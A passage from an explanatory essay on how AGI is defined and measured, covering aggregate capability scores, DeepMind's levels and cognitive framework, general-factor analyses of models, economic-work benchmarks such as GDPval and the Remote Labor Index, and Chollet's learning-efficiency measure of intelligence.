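Fourati had to replace each zero with a millionth, because the formula breaks down at zero when p is negative. This is why Fourati's results include a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, although the true value is 0%. A floor of a thousandth would have given 31%, and a floor of a billionth 8%. The overall score depends less on this choice. Without any floor, GPT-5 would get about 22%. (Fourati also started from an arithmetic mean of 58%, a point above the published figure, which hardly changes the result.)

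Fourati's measure lowers a system's score sharply for a single gap. A system with nine perfect scores and one zero would have an arithmetic mean of 90% but score less than 40% on Fourati's measure. The measure also raises the score sharply when a gap begins to close. Raising GPT-5's memory storage from 0% to 30% would add three points to its arithmetic mean but increase its geometric mean from 0% to 54%.

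A score of zero seems too low for a person who can't form new memories, since they may still talk and reason well. But 90% seems too high, since they may be unable to live alone. As evidence for the stricter measure, Fourati points out that GPT-5's 24% on that measure is closer than 58% to its scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles. This is weak evidence, because percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance.

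A deeper problem with strict averages is that the result depends on how finely someone divides the abilities, because a finer division is more likely to include a score of zero. When Fourati applied a weighted geometric mean to the parts of on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score for that ability dropped from 70% to 19%.

Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded much of this in their paper. They warned that the total score could be misleading, gave the example of a system that scores 90% but has amnesia, and recommended publishing all ten scores. Fourati agrees that no single number can capture general intelligence.

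### Levels instead of a total

Google DeepMind's earlier framework has no total score. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, the paper that introduced "Levels of AGI", reviewed nine existing definitions and drew six principles from them:

- Judge a system by what it can do, whatever goes on inside it.
- Measure both generality and performance.
- Require mental tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones.
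- Count what a system is able to do even if nobody has put it to use, since laws or social resistance may keep a capable system off the market.
- Test it on realistic tasks that people value.
- Define stages along the way and not just a finish line.

The resulting grid defines each level by comparison with people. The examples are from September 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
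|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Online marketplaces where people do small tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
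| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None (this would be superintelligence) |

DeepMind originally called the fourth level "Virtuoso". A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most mental tasks, so a few excellent results don't raise it. Morris and colleagues therefore rated the chatbots of 2023 only "Emerging". They considered them competent at short essays and simple programming, but still "Emerging" in mathematics and factual accuracy.

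People who disagree about AGI may simply have different levels in mind. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had arrived by 2023 at "Emerging". Most traditional definitions fit "Competent", while OpenAI's definition, in terms of economically valuable work, fits "Exceptional" better.

From the second level up, the percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill. A machine's written English, for instance, is compared with that of fluent, literate speakers. This makes sense for one task, but no human could meet the standard across many tasks. A "Competent AGI" would have to write Finnish as well as a typical Finnish speaker, keep accounts as well as a typical accountant and program as well as a typical programmer. Hendrycks and colleagues use a much narrower standard, comparing a machine with one well-educated adult.

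The grid doesn't specify how many tasks a system must master. Morris and colleagues expected the share to be very high but below 100%, because people can't do every task either. They wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Showing that a system falls short of a level would be simpler, since testers would only need to find things that people can typically do and the system can't.

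*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to the DeepMind grid because it has five grades of performance but treats generality as all or nothing. Their own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), proposes a graded scale of generality. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the grid for making generality explicit, but finds no agreed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks. Those decisions remain tied to DeepMind, which also builds systems that the grid would rate.

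### DeepMind's cognitive framework

In 2026, Burnell and colleagues proposed a framework meant to supply the missing tests. They argue that earlier tests, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover all of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with real people. Legg, who had once sought a definition that made no reference to people, co-authored both this framework and the levels.

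Burnell and colleagues divide the mind into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones. The researchers leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want testers to record it.

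The protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of the sample the system beats in each faculty and publish the ten results as a profile, with margins of error.

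According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the human median in any of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and would probably struggle with some real situations. A system above the median in all ten would match at least half the people in the sample, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost any of them.

The middle standard is harder to meet than it sounds. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, about one person in eleven would be. In either case, most people would fail a test that supposedly represents the ordinary human level. The share who would pass depends on how strongly human abilities correlate, which is what *g* measures.

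Burnell and colleagues did not test any real systems, and the profiles in their paper are hypothetical. They say that good tests are largely missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that they are working with academic researchers to build them.

### Does a human test measure the same thing in a machine?

A short intelligence test is useful because psychologists have checked, on many thousands of people, that its scores correlate with other abilities and with performance at school and work. These checks establish that the test is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure, but only for people. Machines may reach the same answers in a different way, and Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that researchers would have to re-examine psychological tests before using them on computers.

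Psychologists use Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete a pattern of shapes, to measure reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did worse than most people when given the problems as pictures, but scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people when given the same problems as text. The picture version had mainly been measuring how well the models could process the images. People with normal vision see the shapes effortlessly, so for them it does measure reasoning.

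One test of working memory is to hear four nonsense words and put them in alphabetical order. For a person, the difficulty is holding the words in mind. A language model has the words in its prompt throughout, so its task is more like that of a person working from a written list. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text, but it is not clear that these marks mean the same as a person's.

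Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this problem. They advise testers to reword questions, in case a model has seen them in training, and they treat a good score on any particular set of questions as necessary but not sufficient. They also test many narrow abilities separately, so that strength in one is less likely to mask weakness in another. These precautions guard against cheating and lucky results, but they don't show that a machine that passes will have the other abilities that usually come with a high score in people. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to show how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks. *Defining Intelligence* calls for a new discipline of "AI metrics" to check whether tests of machines are reliable and valid, as psychologists do with tests of people.

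Another objection is that a list of human abilities is the wrong test for AGI. *a bad definition of agi* accepts that a system scoring 100% would have to be as versatile as a person, but argues that a very different kind of mind could be just as capable and still fail. Its example is from Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which a single wolf-like creature is no cleverer than a wolf, but a pack of four or five forms one intelligent person. Testing a system with some of its parts switched off might miss its intelligence, just as examining one member of the pack would. This is a good reason not to treat a low score as proof that a system isn't intelligent, but it is a weaker objection to the definition itself, which only concerns whether a machine matches a person.

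### Do machines have a general factor?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. If the same were true of AI systems, we could learn a lot about a system from a few tests, and "general intelligence" would have a clear statistical meaning. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for a general factor behind AI performance by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests.

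Krakauer collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, although 58% of the entries were missing. The main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. It applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. If *n* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, that combination captures (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of the variation. For four tests, this is 25% when *r* is 0 and about 92% when *r* is 0.9.

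In people, the general factor typically captures 40–60% of the variation in test scores. In Krakauer's study of 19 models, it captured 90%. But newer models are better at nearly everything, which makes all the scores rise together. To remove this trend, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each model fell above or below it. The general factor's share dropped to 77%, still higher than in people. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac found 66% across 591 models.

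The "fall" in the paper's title comes from comparing models of about the same age. The general factor captured 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the next six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to companies first following the same recipe of larger models and more data, then specialising. The share fell to 64% among the four models that followed, measured on four of the benchmarks. Krakauer also found signs of a second factor separating long chains of reasoning from broad recall, but could not confirm it statistically. With so few models in each group, the decline is plausible but not well established.

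Krakauer also argues that abilities trade off against each other beneath the general factor. With that factor removed, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because when five tests contribute almost equally to a general factor, as these did, the remainders must add up to nearly zero for each model, which by itself makes the average correlation about −0.25. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with advanced science (0.59), as did school mathematics with programming (0.53).

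Psychologists disagree about what *g* is even in people. Some see it as a real capacity, such as the brain's efficiency, that makes people better or worse at everything. Others think it is only a summary of test scores, which would appear if different tests drew on overlapping skills or if abilities helped one another to develop. Among machines, a general factor could also arise because they learn from much the same text and their developers aim for high scores on the same benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the factor they found "artificial general achievement", and *Defining Intelligence* also concludes that the evidence points more to achievement than to intelligence.

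A general factor describes differences within a group, so it could not show that any particular machine was AGI. A set of feeble programs would have a strong general factor if some were slightly less feeble at everything. A general factor also can't reveal an ability that the whole group lacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, so a test of storage would not have told them apart. CHC has a similar limitation because it comes from studying how people differ. An ability that every healthy adult had to the same degree would produce no factor, so a test based on CHC could fail to detect that a machine lacked it.

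## Can AGI be defined by the work a machine can do?

The psychological tests leave out job skills, so even a perfect score wouldn't show which jobs a machine could take over. OpenAI's 2018 Charter instead defines AGI by the work it can do, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the Charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with good values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published principles in April 2026 that focus more on the present and less on a future AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). The Charter's wording is still the best-known economic definition, but anyone applying it must first decide how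 to interpret almost every phrase.

### What the Charter leaves open

OpenAI gave no measure of "highly autonomous", although a machine's usefulness depends heavily on how much supervision it needs. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI test based on professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 finished tasks 90 times as fast as professionals, taking about 4.5 minutes on average compared with 404. That figure leaves out the time needed to check GPT-5's work, which was 109 minutes, and the work beat the professional's only 39% of the time. If the professional redoes the task in the other 61% of cases, the average time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without GPT-5.

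"Outperform humans" could refer to a novice, a typical worker or the best in the field. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of researchers, used the median person paid to do the task in that year. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, a much higher standard. "Outperform" is also ambiguous, since a machine might do better work than a person but cost more.

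"Most" needs a unit. Suppose a firm's work consists of ten tasks, and a machine can do six of them.

| | Tasks | Hours a week | Hourly wage | Weekly wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work the machine can do | 6 | 450 | $22 | $9,900 |
| Work only people can do | 4 | 550 | $42 | $23,100 |
| **Machine's share** | **60%** | **45%** | | **30%** |

The machine can do most of the firm's work if we count tasks, but not if we count hours or wages. The count of tasks also depends on who draws up the list. If a consultant split each of the other four tasks in two, the machine's share would drop to six out of fourteen, or 43%, even though neither the machine nor the firm had changed.

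The choice of unit also affects test results. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects with known prices. The best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total price. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1% against 1.7%), but GPT-5's were worth more ($1,180 against $858).

The Charter's definition doesn't mention physical work, but on a plain reading "economically valuable work" includes it. Gubrud's 1997 definition also covered physical work, such as running a mine. Other definitions leave physical work out. METR reserves "AGI" for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work, do it as well as an expert and handle complicated projects lasting months. Ethan Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, requires only that an AI match most experts at most intellectual tasks that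 people can do on a computer. He admits that this excludes most jobs, because using a computer is only one of the tasks they involve.

The list of valuable work also changes as machines take over parts of it. If the machine in the example does its six tasks for almost nothing, the firm will stop paying people to do them. It will then pay wages only for the other four tasks, so the machine's share of currently paid work falls from 30% to zero. By that measure, automation can never bring a machine closer to doing "most" valuable work. Fixing the list to a specific year, as the 2019 survey did, avoids this problem.

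But a fixed list of tasks goes out of date. Mazeika and colleagues point out that when electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, those people could learn other jobs and the calculators could not. They expect that an AI able to do all of today's remote work would be general enough to learn future remote work, unless its developers had fitted it too closely to today's tasks. That is plausible, but nobody could confirm it until the new jobs existed.

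### Tasks, occupations and the whole economy

Researchers who survey AI experts have tried to write more exact definitions. One is high-level machine intelligence, which means that machines working without human help could do every task better than people and at a lower cost. Another is full automation of labour, which is achieved when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions cover what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and leave out cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

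The 2019 survey used a looser version called human-level machine intelligence. It required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker, and took its tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Machines only had to do this "collectively", so a thousand narrow systems, each able to do one job, could meet the standard without any of them being general. They could also meet the standard of full automation of labour. Both standards describe what technology as a whole can do, while most people who say "AGI" have a single system in mind. OpenAI's definition uses the plural "systems", which could mean either.

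Transformative AI is a broader idea, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, regardless of what any particular machine can do. Some writers define AGI itself by its economic effects. METR gives two examples. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, suggested a standard of 10% annual growth in the world economy, and a reported agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI used $100 billion in profits. At 10% a year, the world economy would double in a little over seven years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

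Small changes in these definitions can greatly change forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some gave forecasts for high-level machine intelligence and others for full automation of labour. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues estimated a probability curve from each person's answers, then averaged the curves. The table gives the year in which the average forecast reached 50%, along with results from two earlier surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 survey.

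| Survey | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In the 2023 survey, researchers expected full automation to come 69 years after high-level machine intelligence, and the gap was even larger in the other two surveys. This is odd, because an occupation seems to be made up of tasks. A machine that could do every task a surgeon does could presumably do the surgeon's job, so full automation should come at about the same time as high-level machine intelligence, or earlier.

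Grace and colleagues don't know why, but the questions differed in some other ways. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some people may also have estimated when employers would actually replace workers, although they were told to consider only feasibility.

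The question format also affected the forecasts. People asked to name the year for a given probability put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, compared with 34 years for people asked to give the probability for a given year.

These dates are too old to use as current forecasts. The predicted date for machines doing every task moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023. The gap between the dates given under the two wordings is more durable evidence, since it appeared in all three surveys. A headline that experts expect "human-level AI" by some year is hard to interpret without knowing which question they answered.

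### Two tests of paid work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use samples of actual work instead of forecasts. Their first results, published weeks apart in autumn 2025, seemed to contradict each other.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | 1,320 tasks written by professionals, based on their own jobs | 240 projects, mostly ones freelancers had already completed |
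| Coverage | 44 occupations | 23 kinds of freelance work |
| Typical results | Reports, spreadsheets and slides | 3D models, videos, audio and building designs |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Graders' question | Which result is better, or are they equal? | Would a reasonable client accept the AI's result as matching the person's? |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |

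Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output and chose the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each. They counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency. To score the models, other professionals compared results on 220 of the tasks without being told which came from a machine, though they could sometimes tell from a model's style.

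Mazeika and colleagues bought most of their projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each project came with the client's brief, the necessary files and the freelancer's finished work. Three people judged each AI result by majority vote. Some failures were basic. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and nearly 18% of all results included corrupted files.

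*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, reported that the best scores by February 2026 were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the index. The difference in scoring doesn't explain so large a gap, because GDPval is, if anything, stricter on work that is usable but slightly worse than a person's. GDPval counts such work as a loss, and this was the most common kind of loss for GPT-5. On the index, the same work may still pass if a client would accept it.

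The scoring affects what a percentage means. Suppose two equally skilled professionals did the GDPval tasks and the graders called 14% of the pairs equal, as they did for the model that scored 74%. Each professional would win 43% of the time and tie 14%, for a score of 57%, so the model's 74% is better than parity. On the index, an equally skilled freelancer should score close to 100%, because a client could accept both versions.

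The kind of work explains more. Mazeika and colleagues needed projects that graders could inspect by eye or ear, which favoured design and multimedia, while over half of GDPval's tasks involve research. Models were much better with text than with images, video or 3D software. Brand and Burnham also cite the index's longer projects as a likely reason. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, in later results from the index, success did not fall as projects got longer. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they still failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

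Some of the early failures were due to the test conditions. At first, agents tested on the index had only an hour per project and little of the software designers use. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours, installed more than 30 professional applications and added a second AI to criticise the work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then scored 15.8%, so the rise from 2.5% came partly from better models and partly from better conditions. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026. Much of the work on the index is visual, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in vision as well as coding and reasoning.

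Even a perfect score on either test would not show that a machine could replace the people who do this work. Both tests give the machine everything it needs at the start, while an employee often has to find out what the task is. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their instructions to 42% of the original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The index also leaves out projects that involve talking to a client or working in a team.

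Epoch AI has tried to include more of this context by testing models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. A research plan that meets two-thirds of its requirements may be useless, so this doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the jobs. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

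### Ability, price and adoption

An economic definition is attractive mainly because people can observe much of what it refers to. They don't need a theory of intelligence to see whether a client would accept a machine's floor plan. Official statistics already include wages and working hours. For governments that have to plan for unemployment, training and tax, the work that machines can do matters more than their scores on a memory test.

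But economic measures depend on a machine's price as well as its ability. Mazeika and colleagues track the cost of completing all their projects by the cheapest successful method, human or AI, and call the percentage drop "autoflation". Suppose freelancers charge $200 for one project and $800 for another, and an AI can do only the first, for $50. The total cost falls from $1,000 to $850, so autoflation is 15%. If the AI company raises its price to $250, autoflation returns to zero, even though the AI can still do the same work.

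If a definition of AGI requires machines to work "more cheaply" than people, whether a system qualifies depends on local wages. A machine that costs $15 an hour would qualify in a country where people earn $40 an hour for the same work, but not in one where they earn $8.

Price also affects which work people test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing tasks by their share of the economy, as GDPval does, because many tasks aren't worth the price of the most advanced models. Their benchmark covers fields where they expect those models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. This selection is sensible for tracking the best models' commercial value, but it makes the benchmark a poor test of generality.

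Another problem with defining AGI by growth or profit is that both depend on regulation and adoption as well as on what a machine can do. A law that reserved medical diagnosis for doctors would reduce a machine's economic effect without making it any worse at diagnosis. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so a growth threshold might be met only long after someone had built AGI. The threshold could also be met without AGI if growth rose for some other reason, such as a new source of cheap energy.

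The survey definitions avoid much of this because they are based on what machines could do, but that makes it harder to observe whether they have been met. Official statistics record only the work machines actually do, so finding out what they could do takes tests like GDPval and the index, which require choices about tasks and graders.

Economic definitions, like Legg and Hutter's measure, don't account for how much training a machine needed. If two machines are equally good at bookkeeping, these definitions can't show which would learn a new job faster.

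## Why do some researchers define intelligence by how efficiently it learns?

The argument for defining intelligence by learning efficiency comes mainly from François Chollet, then a researcher at Google and later a co-founder of ARC Prize. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that a high score at a task reveals little about a machine's intelligence, because its developers can raise the score by building in knowledge of the task or supplying enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a learner turns its existing knowledge and its experience into skill at tasks it has not met before.

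### How developers can buy skill

Deep Blue, for example, relied on built-in knowledge to play chess. In the 1970s many researchers thought that a machine would need planning, learning and most other kinds of human reasoning to play chess well. Deep Blue's engineers found shortcuts that had little to do with how people think, and they learned almost nothing that applied beyond similar board games.

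Chollet illustrates how far training data can go by describing a program that only looks things up. It stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each paired with a good action. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the action. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game, but it would be no better at coping with anything unlike its stored examples.

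OpenAI Five, a program trained on 45,000 years' worth of play, beat top players at the video game Dota 2. It played a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of OpenAI opening the program to the public, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

People tend to treat skill at chess as a sign of intelligence because in humans it is one. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used a general ability to learn it and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. That inference fails for a machine whose engineers did the thinking. Chollet writes that such a program is "no more intelligent than the ink and paper" of a written proof. He also defends critics who stop calling a task intelligent as soon as a machine can do it, a habit developers have long complained about. He thinks these critics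 have noticed something real, since the intelligence was in the people who built the machine. In a later analogy reported by The Decoder, he compares skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building roads to new places.

Earlier psychologists had similar ideas. Chen quotes H. Woodrow, who described intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and points out that people more often call a child gifted for learning fast than for knowing a lot. Raymond Cattell, whose work underlies the CHC model, separated "fluid" intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from the "crystallized" knowledge and skills they already have. Chollet thinks AI researchers have mostly measured the crystallized kind.

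### Chollet's formula

Chollet distinguishes the learner from the programs it produces. During training, the learner receives a series of situations from a task. For each one, it writes a program that responds, then uses the feedback to revise its internal state. After training, the final program responds to new situations without the learner, and the program's average score is its skill. For a video game, the learner might be the algorithm that trains a neural network, and the program would be the trained network.

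With slightly simplified symbols, the learner's intelligence is:

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × G / (P + E)]

The scope is the set of tasks in the average. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is how much someone values solving it. Chollet accepts that these values are subjective. He gives weight to tasks that matter to people and rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put all intelligence on one absolute scale.

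C is a curriculum, meaning everything that happens in one course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only the curricula that bring the learner up to θ. If a learner reaches that level only half the time, it gets about half the credit. Better teaching can also raise the result, so a fair comparison requires equally good teaching.

The other three terms use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long.

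P stands for priors, the share of this solution that the learner contains before training. If the untrained learner needs 800 more bits to complete the solution, P is 0.2. Knowledge irrelevant to the task barely raises P.

E stands for experience, the relevant new information that the learner receives. If one piece of feedback would let a perfect learner cut the missing information from 800 bits to 750, that step adds 50/1,000, or 0.05, to E. If the actual learner doesn't absorb the feedback and needs it again, the repeat also adds to E. A slow learner's E can therefore be far more than 1.

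G, or generalization difficulty, is the share of the solution that is still missing once you have the untrained learner and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. (This follows Chollet's formula; his wording instead describes the share that these two explain.) If that program also works on the new situations, G is zero and the task adds nothing to the score.

Chollet illustrates this difficulty with points on a line. In training, the point at −0.75 is labelled "false" and the point at 0.15 is labelled "true". The rule "true if above zero" is short and fits both, but it fails if the next point, at −0.1, turns out to be true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearest one labels the new point correctly, because −0.1 is 0.25 from the true point and 0.65 from the false one. Legg and Hutter's measure gives higher scores to agents that expect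 simple patterns, but Chollet argues that preparing for an uncertain future may require keeping information that the simplest rule leaves out.

A simplified case with round numbers shows what the ratio does. Two systems reach the same skill at the same task.

| | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 100 | 100 |
| Priors | 20 | 20 |
| Experience | 30 | 980 |
| Priors plus experience | 50 | 1,000 |
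| Difficulty divided by priors plus experience | 2 | 0.1 |

The two learners would get the same score on a test of skill, but the fast learner's ratio is twenty times higher. The slow learner's developers could not improve its ratio by doing most of the training beforehand and calling the result built-in knowledge, because priors of 970 and experience of 30 still add up to 1,000.

In the actual formula, difficulty (G) can't exceed 1 − P, where P is the learner's priors, because difficulty counts only what the learner doesn't already know. With priors of 0.2, difficulty is at most 0.8, and the two ratios become at most 1.6 and 0.08. Priors lower a score by both shrinking the top of the fraction and enlarging the bottom. A system that starts with 90% of the solution can't score above 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, however little training it needs.

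Chollet's formula counts the relevant information a system receives, not how much it reads. A system that read a million irrelevant pages to find one useful fact, and absorbed it immediately, would be counted as having the same experience as one that read only the right page. Chollet designed it this way so that a learner would not be penalized for noisy or repetitive teaching. The popular argument that an intelligent machine should need few documents is therefore stricter than his formula. A language model's trillions of tokens lower its score only if they contain information relevant to the task being tested, or if the model needed the same lesson many times.

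### Learning from one example

Cognitive scientists had already been comparing people and machines by how few examples they needed to learn. In a 2015 paper in *Science*, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people a single handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked them to find the same character among 20 drawn by someone else. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, compared with 13.5% for a conventional deep neural network and 3.3% for a program the researchers had designed for the task.

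Their program treated a character as a set of instructions for moving a pen, made up of strokes and the ways they join. It had learned what strokes usually look like from 30 other alphabets. It could then learn a new character from one example, but only because it already contained a lot of information about handwriting. In Chollet's terms, the program needed little experience because it had large priors.

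Lake and Tenenbaum extended the argument with Tomer Ullman and Samuel Gershman in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016). One of their examples was a DeepMind system that had learned to play Atari video games. It trained for about 924 hours on each game, while a professional player practised for about two. On Frostbite, it still scored less than a tenth as much as the professional. The researchers proposed that machines should start, as infants seem to, with a basic grasp of how objects move and what people want.

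Chollet also wants machines to start with some knowledge. Drawing on developmental psychology, he lists four kinds that people seem to have from birth or soon after:

- Objects hold together and continue to exist.
- Some things are agents that pursue goals.
- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

Chollet attributes people's ability to learn quickly to the assumptions they start with, since nobody can learn from data without assuming something about it. To compare a machine fairly with people, he wants it to start with about the same knowledge as a person.

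### A learner instead of a finished expert

Joscha Bach's standard covers size and computing power as well as data. He describes a compact machine that has "read far less than us" yet learns much better. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet or use vast computing power to answer the simplest question. Chollet had mentioned efficiency in computing, time and energy as possible additions to his formula, but left them out because he thought information was the most useful focus for research. Bach's standard also fits superintelligence more naturally than AGI, because it requires a machine to learn much better than people do.

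Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, applies a similar idea to superintelligence. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that the term "AGI" had misled people by making them imagine a machine that could already do everything. By that standard, he said, "a human being is not an AGI", because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and has to keep learning. He described superintelligence as more like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an excellent student who knows little at first and then learns to be a programmer or a doctor.

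Patel restated this as "a mind which can learn to do every single job", and Sutskever agreed. Patel contrasted this definition with OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI by the work a system can already do. Sutskever's 15-year-old would count as AGI under the first definition on its first day, but not under the Charter's, because it couldn't yet do any skilled job. That difference would shrink as it learned.

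Sutskever explained his dissatisfaction with current models by comparing two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever asked Patel which would have the better career, and Patel chose the second. Sutskever said that models were like the first student, only more so.

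The comparison is persuasive, but it uses quick learning as a sign of later ability and doesn't show that intelligence consists of learning quickly. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever answered that the student had "the 'it' factor". His answer leaves open whether the student learned better or started with more relevant knowledge, the distinction Chollet's formula is supposed to capture.

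Chollet has since put more emphasis on how a learner gathers its own experience. In the summary of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) asked for tests of how well machines explore unfamiliar environments, as well as how well they infer rules and acquire skills.

### The slow learner that can do everything

Suppose a machine needs the equivalent of a thousand years of practice to learn each job. Its developers provide that practice in a month of simulation, and the machine ends up doing every job as well as an expert. Most people would call it general, and it would meet the economic definitions, but Chollet's formula would give it a very low score.

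Chollet accepts part of this objection. He writes that measuring skill at a task is perfectly appropriate if the goal is only to do that task as specified. He wants a different measure for machines that must handle situations their creators did not plan for. A machine that can do every existing job might fail at a new one.

How serious that failure would be depends on how easily developers can supply more experience. If they can simulate the new job, the machine will be ready a month later, which is faster than most people could retrain, and its slow learning mainly adds to the cost. Efficiency matters most when experience is scarce, dangerous or expensive. It is much harder to simulate a disease with twelve known patients, or a negotiation that will happen only once. Chollet also cites driving, because one study found that even 30 million training situations were not enough for a neural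 network to learn to drive by imitation alone.

Machines can also make up for slow learning in a way that people can't. Patel pointed out that copies of one model could learn different jobs at the same time and then combine what they had learned. Even if each copy learned no faster than a person, the combined model could soon do far more than any one person.

### Efficiency and generality

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) supports Chollet's definition and argues that a system that is more intelligent in this sense must also be more general, because it can apply its ability to a wider range of skills. This doesn't follow, because a program could learn new card games after a single hand and be unable to learn anything else.

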